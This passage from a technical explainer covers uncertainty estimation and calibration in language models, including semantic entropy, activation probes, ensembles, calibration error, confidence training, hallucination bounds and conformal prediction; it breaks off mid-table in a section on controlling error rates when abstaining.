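Sampling methods ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning rather than wording, in four steps:

1. Sample several answers, for example ten.
2. Use a separate language model to check whether each answer implies the other, and group those that do.
3. Divide the size of each group by the number of samples to get its share, p.
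4. Add up −p × ln p over the groups.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and six of the ten samples say Canberra, three say Sydney and one says Melbourne. The entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Some versions weight each group by the token probabilities of its answers, but counting the answers works for any model that returns text.

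Other agreement scores allow for partial similarity instead of sorting answers into strict groups. One of them, Deg, is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, Deg is 1 − (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54 in this example. A related score, EigV, estimates the number of distinct meanings, which is 3 here.

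Sampling takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one set of short questions, semantic entropy took roughly 5,000 to 17,000 times as much computation as a token-probability score, depending on the model. The ratio is so large mainly because the model already computes the token probabilities as it writes the answer, so reusing them takes almost no extra work. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If a model gives the same answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will agree about 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy will then be zero even though the model answers differently 10% of the time.

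### When every sample repeats the same error

If all ten sampled answers are Sydney, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten samples of Canberra also score 0, and taking more samples won't change the score if the model always gives the same answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated errors. They counted an error as repeated if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. These are their AUROCs for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on science questions:

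| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The drop for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. Entropy can't go below zero, so a wrong answer with zero entropy can at best be scored as equally uncertain as a right one. The other two drops are more informative, because they mean that repeated errors also resemble right answers in their probabilities and in the network's internal values.

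Larger models made far fewer varying errors in these tests, but about as many repeated ones. If that continues, sampling will miss a growing share of errors. A second model may help, since different models often repeat different errors. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated an error, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a second model's internal values to the probe raised its AUROC on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

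### Probes and new data

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a network's activations, the values inside it, whether its answer is right. To build one, an engineer collects the model's answers to a few hundred questions, marks them, records the activations behind each answer and fits a formula such as

P(right) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · f + b)))

Here f is the list of activations, and w and b are fitted constants. After that, each new answer needs only one cheap calculation.

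Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared probes built on 19 kinds of internal information. Simple linear probes were hard to beat on familiar data, and 128 to 256 marked answers were usually enough. The quality of the marking mattered more than the number of marked answers. On science questions, marks based on word overlap with the reference answer matched a human's 55% of the time, compared with 94% for marks from a language model.

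Srey and colleagues also tested the probes on new datasets, some with the same kind of question and some with a different kind, such as multiple choice instead of short answers. These are the average AUROCs:

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same kind of question | Different kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer so far | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
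| Variation between layers, plus token entropy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The first column averages five models and the others cover only one, so the sizes of the drops are approximate, but the ranking still reverses. Probes with detailed inputs probably learn patterns specific to one format, while probes given a cruder summary have fewer such patterns to learn.

Long texts gave a similar result. Srey and colleagues trained a probe on 256 factual claims from biographies. Its AUROC was 0.78 on other claims from that set but averaged 0.62 on eight other sets, on subjects such as books and cities. The entropy of the token probabilities, which needs no training, averaged 0.68 on the same eight sets. Probes trained on a mixture of short questions did better on this model, but on two other models the scores that need no training were often as good or better.

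Other tests of transfer disagree, perhaps because "new data" can mean a small change or a large one. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found no robust transfer between three question-answering datasets and suggests that their different answer formats and error types explain this. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found that detectors trained in one domain failed to generalise to others. But in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), probes stayed well above chance on unfamiliar programming tests.

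A probe can sometimes work without access to the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) feeds the text to a separate open model and uses that model's activations. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on a new question-answering dataset, but lower on dialogue and summaries. A few hundred marked answers from the intended use are a much safer basis for judging any of these probes than a high benchmark score.

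### Bayesian methods and ensembles

Since different parameters can fit the training data about equally well and still give different answers, Bayesian methods average the predictions of many plausible settings, θ₁ to θ_K:

P(answer) ≈ (1/K) × sum over k of P(answer, given θ_k)

Engineers can find those settings in several ways. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different seeds. Dropout switches off random units during training, and leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different network on each run. The Laplace approximation puts a bell curve around the trained parameters, which is wider where the loss is flatter because a wider range of values is plausible there.

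Ensembles, Laplace approximations and dropout are all hard to use on very large models. Training an ensemble of five models with 70 billion parameters each would take five times as much computation as training one, and storing them at two bytes per parameter would take 700 gigabytes. A full Laplace approximation for one such model requires a number for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10²¹ numbers. Dropout avoids these training and storage demands, but it requires a network trained with dropout and several passes through it for each answer.

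Ou and colleagues describe a common workaround that leaves the main network fixed and applies these methods only to small added matrices. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of parameters, the added matrices might contain 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This makes the methods practical to compute, but it leaves out any uncertainty about the main network, which holds most of the model's knowledge.

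### Splitting the uncertainty

Researchers use the disagreement within an ensemble to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The first term on the right measures aleatoric uncertainty and the second measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble has two members and the question is yes or no. If both give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.69 nats. But each member's entropy is 0.20, so the remaining 0.49 counts as epistemic.

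The formula is exact, but its labels for the two kinds of uncertainty are open to several objections. Members trained on the same text can share gaps in knowledge or mistakes. If they all give Sydney a probability of 0.99, the disagreement is zero although more data would correct them. If they all give 0.5 because the relevant fact was missing from their training data, the formula classes the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric. In long answers, according to Ou and colleagues, the two kinds of uncertainty also interact through the token probabilities and carry over from one token to the next. A single network has no members to compare, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that the network's token probabilities alone can't provide the split.

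Lin and colleagues use the distinction to choose between asking the user, when a request is ambiguous, and looking the answer up, when the model lacks a fact. The size of the disagreement is one clue to which case applies, but it does not reliably measure ambiguity or missing knowledge.

### Comparisons on short answers

Ou and colleagues ran 16 methods on the same short-answer tasks. Deg and EigV had the best average rank across four small models, three datasets and seven measures of quality. None of the 16 was a Bayesian or ensemble method, so the comparison can't show whether those are worth the extra computation.

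The methods were closer in performance than their ranking suggests. On trivia questions, with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, 11 of the 16 methods had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.72. Perplexity, which is based on the average log probability of the tokens, scored 0.71, and semantic entropy scored 0.70. When the same model answered school mathematics problems without writing out any working, 14 of the 16 fell below 0.5. No method was much use there, although the estimates are noisy because the model got nearly all of the problems wrong.

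### Long answers

A single score for a page-long answer can't show which sentence is wrong. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split each answer into single claims. They then sampled ten more answers to the same prompt and scored each claim by how strongly those answers implied it.

Across five models and two sets of prompts, the best AUROC for claims ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. For whole sentences it was lower, from 0.57 to 0.72, probably because a sentence can mix true and false claims. The AUROC of the simple check of each claim against the samples was never more than 0.01 below that of the best of the more elaborate claim scores, and using more than five samples brought almost no further gain. With about 25 claims per answer and ten samples, the simple check takes about 250 comparisons,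 while splitting the samples into claims too and comparing every pair would take about 6,250.

The long-answer version of semantic entropy turns each claim into a question and samples new answers. Methods of this kind did poorly on single claims, with AUROCs of at most 0.65. To explain why, Bouchard and colleagues use the example claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. A model asked about Ryan's profession could correctly say comedian, writer or presenter, so different answers don't indicate an error.

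Claim scores can also improve the text. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the least certain half of the claims from one model's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent may search a database, question a customer and change a booking before it finishes, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Lin and colleagues show why multiplying the confidence at each step is not a reliable way to score the whole run, even if every step's confidence is accurate. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed only if a single coin flip lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance, so the product is 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step needs tails instead, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

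The gap can be much wider over many steps. For 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the product is 36%, but the true chance that all of them succeed could be anything from 0% to 95%, depending on how often the steps fail together. Agents can also retry a failed step, which the product doesn't account for.

Oh and colleagues tested token-probability scores and stated confidence on simulated customer service with two large models. The AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared more methods on five models and four sets of tasks:

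| Score | Extra work | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on the finished run | one call | 0.69 |
| Agreement on the final message | three more runs | 0.60 |
| Agreement on the actions taken | three more runs | 0.71 |
| A second model's view of whether the runs had the same outcome | three more runs and three calls | 0.69 |

These averages overstate how well every method would work in practice, because they use whichever version of each score did best on each model and set of tasks. An engineer has to choose the version in advance, and the choice can matter a lot. For one model helping with telecom problems, token probabilities averaged over all the steps had an AUROC of 0.73, but the same score taken from the first step alone had an AUROC of 0.23.

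Repeated errors are a problem here too. One model succeeded in only 11% of the telecom tasks, so the second model was mostly comparing failures with failures, and its AUROC fell to 0.34. Bouchard and Chauhan consider the model's own verdict the best option when compute is limited, and think extra runs are worthwhile when the stakes are high or the runs are already available.

All the scores in the table describe completed runs, but to prevent damage, a warning has to come before the agent sends a payment or deletes a file. Lin and colleagues add that two unfinished runs with the same chance of failure may need different responses, since asking the user a question might rescue one but be too late for the other.

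## Checking and correcting stated confidence

An uncertainty score that ranks answers well can still be badly calibrated. Engineers can measure the miscalibration, correct part of it with a simple formula, and correct more with further training.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, an engineer marks a set of the model's answers as right or wrong, sorts them into bins by stated confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

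The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. The smaller gap is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance, but the larger gap is five standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

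The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 75 of the answers at 60% had been right instead of 55. With two bins, the ECE is 0.15. With a single bin for all 200 answers, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. Very narrow bins inflate the ECE, because they hold few answers and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to the total. In a bin of ten answers at 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model has an average gap of about 0.10, compared with 0.01 in a bin of 1,000. Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same bins and similar numbers of answers.

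A low ECE also doesn't make the confidence useful. If the model in the first example stated its average accuracy of 65% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the user couldn't tell which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports AUROC alongside ECE.

### Rescaling the confidence

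*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew attention to the problem by comparing old and new image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network with a 1990s design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 0.165. After a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose.

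Platt scaling, a method from 1999, corrects the confidence without changing the network:

1. Set aside some marked answers that played no part in training.
2. Convert each confidence p into log odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. Find the constants a and b for which the new confidence, 1/(1 + e^(−(az + b))), has the lowest log loss on those answers.
4. Use the same constants for new answers, and check the ECE on a third set.

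Temperature scaling uses only one constant, T. For a question with several options, it divides the network's raw score for each option by T before turning the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / (sum over all options j of e^(z_j/T))

With two options, this replaces the odds with their T-th root. If T is 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and 60% (1.5 to 1) becomes 55% (about 1.22 to 1). These match the accuracies in the first example, so a single constant removes almost all of its calibration error. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

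On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible method with about 10,000 constants raised it from 0.165 to 0.255, because it overfitted the 5,000 images used to fit the correction. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration was simple enough for a single constant to capture most of it.

With two options, temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. If a model states 90% and is right 30% of the time, the engineer needs the second constant in Platt scaling. Neither method can separate answers that have the same stated confidence. Suppose a model states 80% on both an easy test, where it gets 90% right, and a hard test, where it gets 60% right. Changing 80% to 75% gives an ECE of zero on an equal mixture of the two tests, but the new confidence is wrong by 15 points on each.

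The correction can also go out of date. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier research in which accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift. It is worth marking some recent answers regularly and checking each type of question separately.

### Effects of post-training

Since the pretraining loss rewards accurate probabilities, pretrained language models should be fairly well calibrated, and they often are. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that reinforcement learning during post-training made its calibration worse. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) reproduces the report's charts.

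The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, grouping answers by meaning. The pretrained version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further on example answers, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. A third version, with additional training to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was significantly miscalibrated. Step-by-step reasoning could also worsen calibration. Size made little difference among pretrained models, and even those with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated.

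Post-training can improve calibration as well as harm it. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found that fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it worsened it. Newer models can also be much better calibrated than older ones. On medical exam questions, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

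### Stated confidence and difficulty

Those results concern the model's internal probabilities, which most users never see. A user can instead ask the model to state how sure it is, but the answer is generated text and may not match those probabilities.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions. Stated confidence averaged 88%, and accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems, where average accuracy was 58.6%, but all except the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

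To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked each model to guess a person's age at death, given the person's sex and current age. Each model also had to give the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the stated average was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

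This pattern, which psychologists also find in people, arises whenever confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. The five reasoning models did much better than the six ordinary chat models:

| Life-expectancy questions | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
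| Correlation between stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated confidences that were multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The two groups' guesses were about equally good, so better guesses don't explain the difference in calibration. But the models in the two groups also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not be the only cause. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the newest systems.

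### Internal signals and stated confidence

An overconfident model may still contain useful information about its own accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found evidence of this in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's activations, how often the model would be right. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state when asked only for a rating. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in one Qwen model's accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in its stated confidence.

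Each probe defines a direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if perpendicular. Here it stayed below 0.04 at every layer, which is close to what two random directions would give in a space with thousands of dimensions. The stated confidence therefore seems to depend little on the accuracy signal.

Miao and Ungar compared the direction that separates high from low stated confidence with the direction that separates high from low accuracy. The cosine between them reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply.

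They then used the first probe, which estimated the chance of a right answer to each question, to correct the stated confidence. They made a calculated change to the activations to push the model towards stating the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for a Llama model, from 0.351 to 0.033 for a Mistral model and from 0.360 to 0.107 for the Qwen model.

This is good evidence that the information was available, but the method takes a lot of compute because each corrected confidence is an average over 50 ratings, generated separately from the answer. An engineer who already has the probe could show its estimate to the user instead. It is also unclear whether the two signals are as separate in larger models, or on questions without a checkable answer.

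### Training for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model answer each question and then state a confidence p. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)²

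As with the Brier score, the second term makes it best to state p = q. The first term rewards the model for being right more often. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the update makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

In their first test, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 35.8% confidence would have an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.230. The trained model's Brier score was 0.166, so it had learned to distinguish between correct and incorrect answers as well as to lower its confidence.

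Guo, Gu and colleagues also compared the method with alternatives on five sets of factual questions:

| Method | Exactly right | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning on target confidences | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
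| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the confident errors but also made the answers worse. Reinforcement learning did best on all three measures. The resulting confidence was useful for deciding when to search. A system that searched only when the trained model was unsure, which was on 48% of questions, got 41.6% exactly right, compared with 28.4% for one that always searched. Some of that gain may come from the trained model's better answers.

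Wang and colleagues found a weakness in this kind of training. Before reinforcement learning, the three reasoning models they examined nearly always stated one of a few high values, even when they were wrong. Fewer than 5% of their answers had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already tries, and the push towards a particular value is proportional to how often the model states it:

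push towards value i = π_i × (expected reward for i − average reward)

Here π_i is the probability of stating value i. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.3, and the model states either 0.95 or 0.3. Under a Brier reward, the push towards 0.3 is about 0.004 if the model states 0.3 only 1% of the time, and 0.106 if it states 0.3 half the time. The push is about 25 times weaker for the model that overstates its confidence more often.

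In a run with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ECE fell during training but the AUROC didn't rise. The model mostly switched between a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The remedy is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 answers to each question and mark them.
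2. Give each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own mark (1 or 0). If 30 were right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. These average 0.6, the true success rate.
3. Choose equal numbers of answers for each target value, since otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. Train the model to state the targets, but to imitate the reasoning only in right answers.

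Wang and colleagues tried this stage with five kinds of reinforcement learning, and it improved the average ECE and AUROC in every case. The table shows the results for one of the five, which uses the same reward as Guo, Gu and colleagues' method. All the training questions were mathematical.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
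| None | 0.344 | 0.72 | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.73 | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.142 | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| Reward for accurate confidence | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| Supervised stage, then that reward | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |

The combination did best, but its ECE was 0.182 on the other tasks, about twice as high as on mathematics. A company that trains a model's confidence on one kind of question still needs to check it on others.

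### Must a calibrated model state falsehoods?

Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated language model must sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. "Calibrated" here means that the model generates statements about as often as similar statements occur in real text. It doesn't refer to the model's stated confidence in an answer.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts:

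1. Some true statements in future text will be absent from the training data. A classic statistical result estimates their share from the fraction of training statements that occur exactly once. If that is 20%, about 20% of future statements will be new.
2. A calibrated model therefore has to generate statements that it hasn't seen about 20% of the time.
3. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones.
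4. So nearly all of that 20% will be false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If a model is trained on 100 million examples, 20% of them have a question that appears with an answer only once, and each question has 364 possible wrong answers, then the model's error rate is at least 0.18 − δ, where δ is a measure of its miscalibration.

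The bound doesn't cover arithmetic or other facts that follow rules, and it gives no reason to expect errors about facts that occur many times in the training data. The bound also depends on its assumptions about unseen facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the original bound becomes vacuous when the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Another version avoids this by also assuming that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally probable on average.

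The most important reply is that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates. The theorem allows this because the system doesn't reproduce the distribution of ordinary text, so δ is large. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models, which learn to match that distribution. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, and the model can still state accurate confidence when it does answer.

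"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the hallucinations that remain after post-training to how benchmarks are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of success raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for abstaining. Access to a search engine doesn't change this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

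"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question, giving one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and abstains on the rest, while model B gives the same 60 answers and guesses the other 40, getting 4 right. Without a penalty for errors, B scores 64 and A scores 60. With a threshold of 90%, each wrong answer loses 9 points, so A still scores 60 but B scores −260.

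The incentive is clear, but Kalai and colleagues didn't measure how much hallucination the new marking would prevent. Experiments by Wang and colleagues offer indirect support, since rewarding only right answers slightly worsened calibration on unfamiliar tasks and rewarding accurate confidence improved it. But those models always had to answer, so the results don't show how well training with the proposed penalties would teach a model when to abstain.

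## Answer sets with a guaranteed error rate

A model that states 90% confidence may be right much less often, even after engineers have adjusted its confidence using past answers. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of possible answers, or a range of numbers, that is guaranteed to contain the right one in at least 90% of cases, or whatever share the user chooses. The guarantee holds for any model, even an inaccurate one, provided the new cases are of the same kind as the ones used to set up the method. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders proved the basic result in 1999.

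### Building a set

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For a trained model and a chosen error rate α, it works as follows:

1. Collect n marked cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model did badly. For a multiple-choice question, the score can be one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
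3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer as if it were the right one, and keep those that score no higher than the threshold.

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set then keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15:

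| Option | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.52 | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | yes |
| C | 0.17 | 0.83 | yes |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |

If the model gave A a probability of 0.93 on an easier question, the set would contain only A. Other uncertainty scores, such as agreement between samples, can replace the probability in step 2.

The same steps work for numerical predictions, and the conformal ranges for extrapolated loss described earlier use a variant of them. To correct ranges that cover slightly too few outcomes, as NeuNeu's did, an engineer can score each past case by how far the outcome fell outside its range, with a negative score if it fell inside. The engineer then widens a new range by the threshold at each end. With a threshold of 0.5 points, a range of 60% to 65% becomes 59.5% to 65.5%.

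### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy it. If we rank the score of the new question's right answer together with the 99 old scores, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

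If the new score is among the 90 smallest of the 100, at most 89 old scores are below it. It is then no higher than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest old score, so the set contains the right answer. If the new score is among the ten largest, at least 90 old scores are below it, and the set misses the right answer. Coverage is exactly 90% if no two scores are equal, and ties can only raise it.

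*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) gives the coverage as b/(n + 1) when the threshold is the b-th smallest of n scores. Rounding up in step 3 keeps coverage between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy, but the old cases must not include training data, because models usually score better on examples they have already seen.

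The 90% is an average over possible sets of old cases as well as over new questions. An engineer who happens to collect 99 unusually easy cases will get a threshold that is too low. Across many collections of 99 cases, the long-run coverage would mostly lie between about 83% and 95%, and with 999 cases, between 88% and 92%. Very high coverage also requires more cases. With α = 0.01 and fewer than 99 cases, the position in step 3 is greater than n, and the only set that keeps the guarantee contains every possible answer.

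### When sets are too large to use

The guarantee holds even with a bad score, but the sets may be too large to be useful. If the scores were random noise, the method would keep each option about 90% of the time, so a set for a ten-option question would hold nine options on average. An inaccurate model also needs larger sets, even with a good score. If its top answer is right 60% of the time, at least 30% of its sets must contain more than one option to reach 90% coverage.

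In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) built 90% answer sets for eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the average set contained 1.4 to 2.6 options, depending on the model. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, it contained 6.2 to 7.8. A set of seven options out of ten rules out very little, though a doctor may find a list of three possible diagnoses helpful. More accurate models should give smaller sets, and a user can also shrink the sets by accepting lower coverage.

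The simple score in step 2 gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover hard groups of questions too rarely and easy ones too often. It also produces an empty set if every option has a probability below 0.15. An alternative score adds up the probabilities from the most probable option down to the one in question. In the example above, the scores would be 0.48, 0.78, 0.95 and 1.00. This usually makes coverage more even, but the sets are larger.

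### Free text

Nobody can list every possible essay or computer program, so step 4 doesn't work for free text. One solution is to sample answers until the set probably contains a good one. Suppose an engineer lets a model make up to 32 attempts at each of 99 programming problems and records the number of the first attempt that passes the tests. If the 90th smallest of these numbers is 12, then 12 attempts at a new problem have at least a 90% chance of including a program that passes the tests, by the same proof as before.

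If the model never solves 15 of the 99 problems, the 90th result is "never", and no number of attempts up to 32 gives the guarantee. In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) use such a score to decide how many attempts a model should make at each problem during reinforcement learning. Coverage can't exceed the share of problems the model solves within the maximum number of attempts, so they set the target about 5 points below that share. They recommend choosing the target and the threshold on separate cases, but their reported results use the same cases for both.

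A set of 12 programs is useful if the user can test them, but a set of 12 medical explanations, of which perhaps one is good, is less useful. In 2024 Victor Quach and coauthors proposed a method that also discards duplicates and poor answers as it samples.

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed another approach, which keeps a single answer and removes its doubtful claims. The basic version needs a confidence for every claim, and 99 past answers with each claim marked true or false. The score of a past answer is the highest confidence among its false claims, because a filter has to remove every claim up to that confidence to remove all the false ones. For example, an answer with true claims at confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 and a false claim at 0.60 has a score of 0.60.

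If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the filter removes every claim in a new answer with a confidence of 0.75 or less. There is then at least a 90% probability that no false claims remain. The filter also removes many true claims, such as the one at 0.40. When a model assigns high confidence to false claims, the threshold may be so high that almost nothing remains. An empty answer still counts as a success because it contains no false claims.

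### Abstaining with a controlled error rate

A system that acts on its answers usually needs one answer, not a set. If it answers only when a 90% set contains a single option, more than 10% of its answers can be wrong, because the 90% applies to all questions and not specifically to the ones it answers. Suppose ten of 100 sets miss the right answer and 20 sets contain a single option. If all ten misses are among those 20, half of the system's answers are wrong.

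A method called Learn then Test controls the error rate among the answers themselves. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, use it with models that choose from a list of options:

1. Split the marked cases into two halves. Use the first to build an uncertainty score and propose several thresholds for answering.
2. On the second half, start with the strictest threshold. Count the answers and errors, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate with 90% confidence.
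3. If the limit is below the target, move on to the next threshold. Stop at the first failure.
4. Use the last threshold that passed, or abstain on everything if none did.

With a target of 10%, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Upper limit on error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
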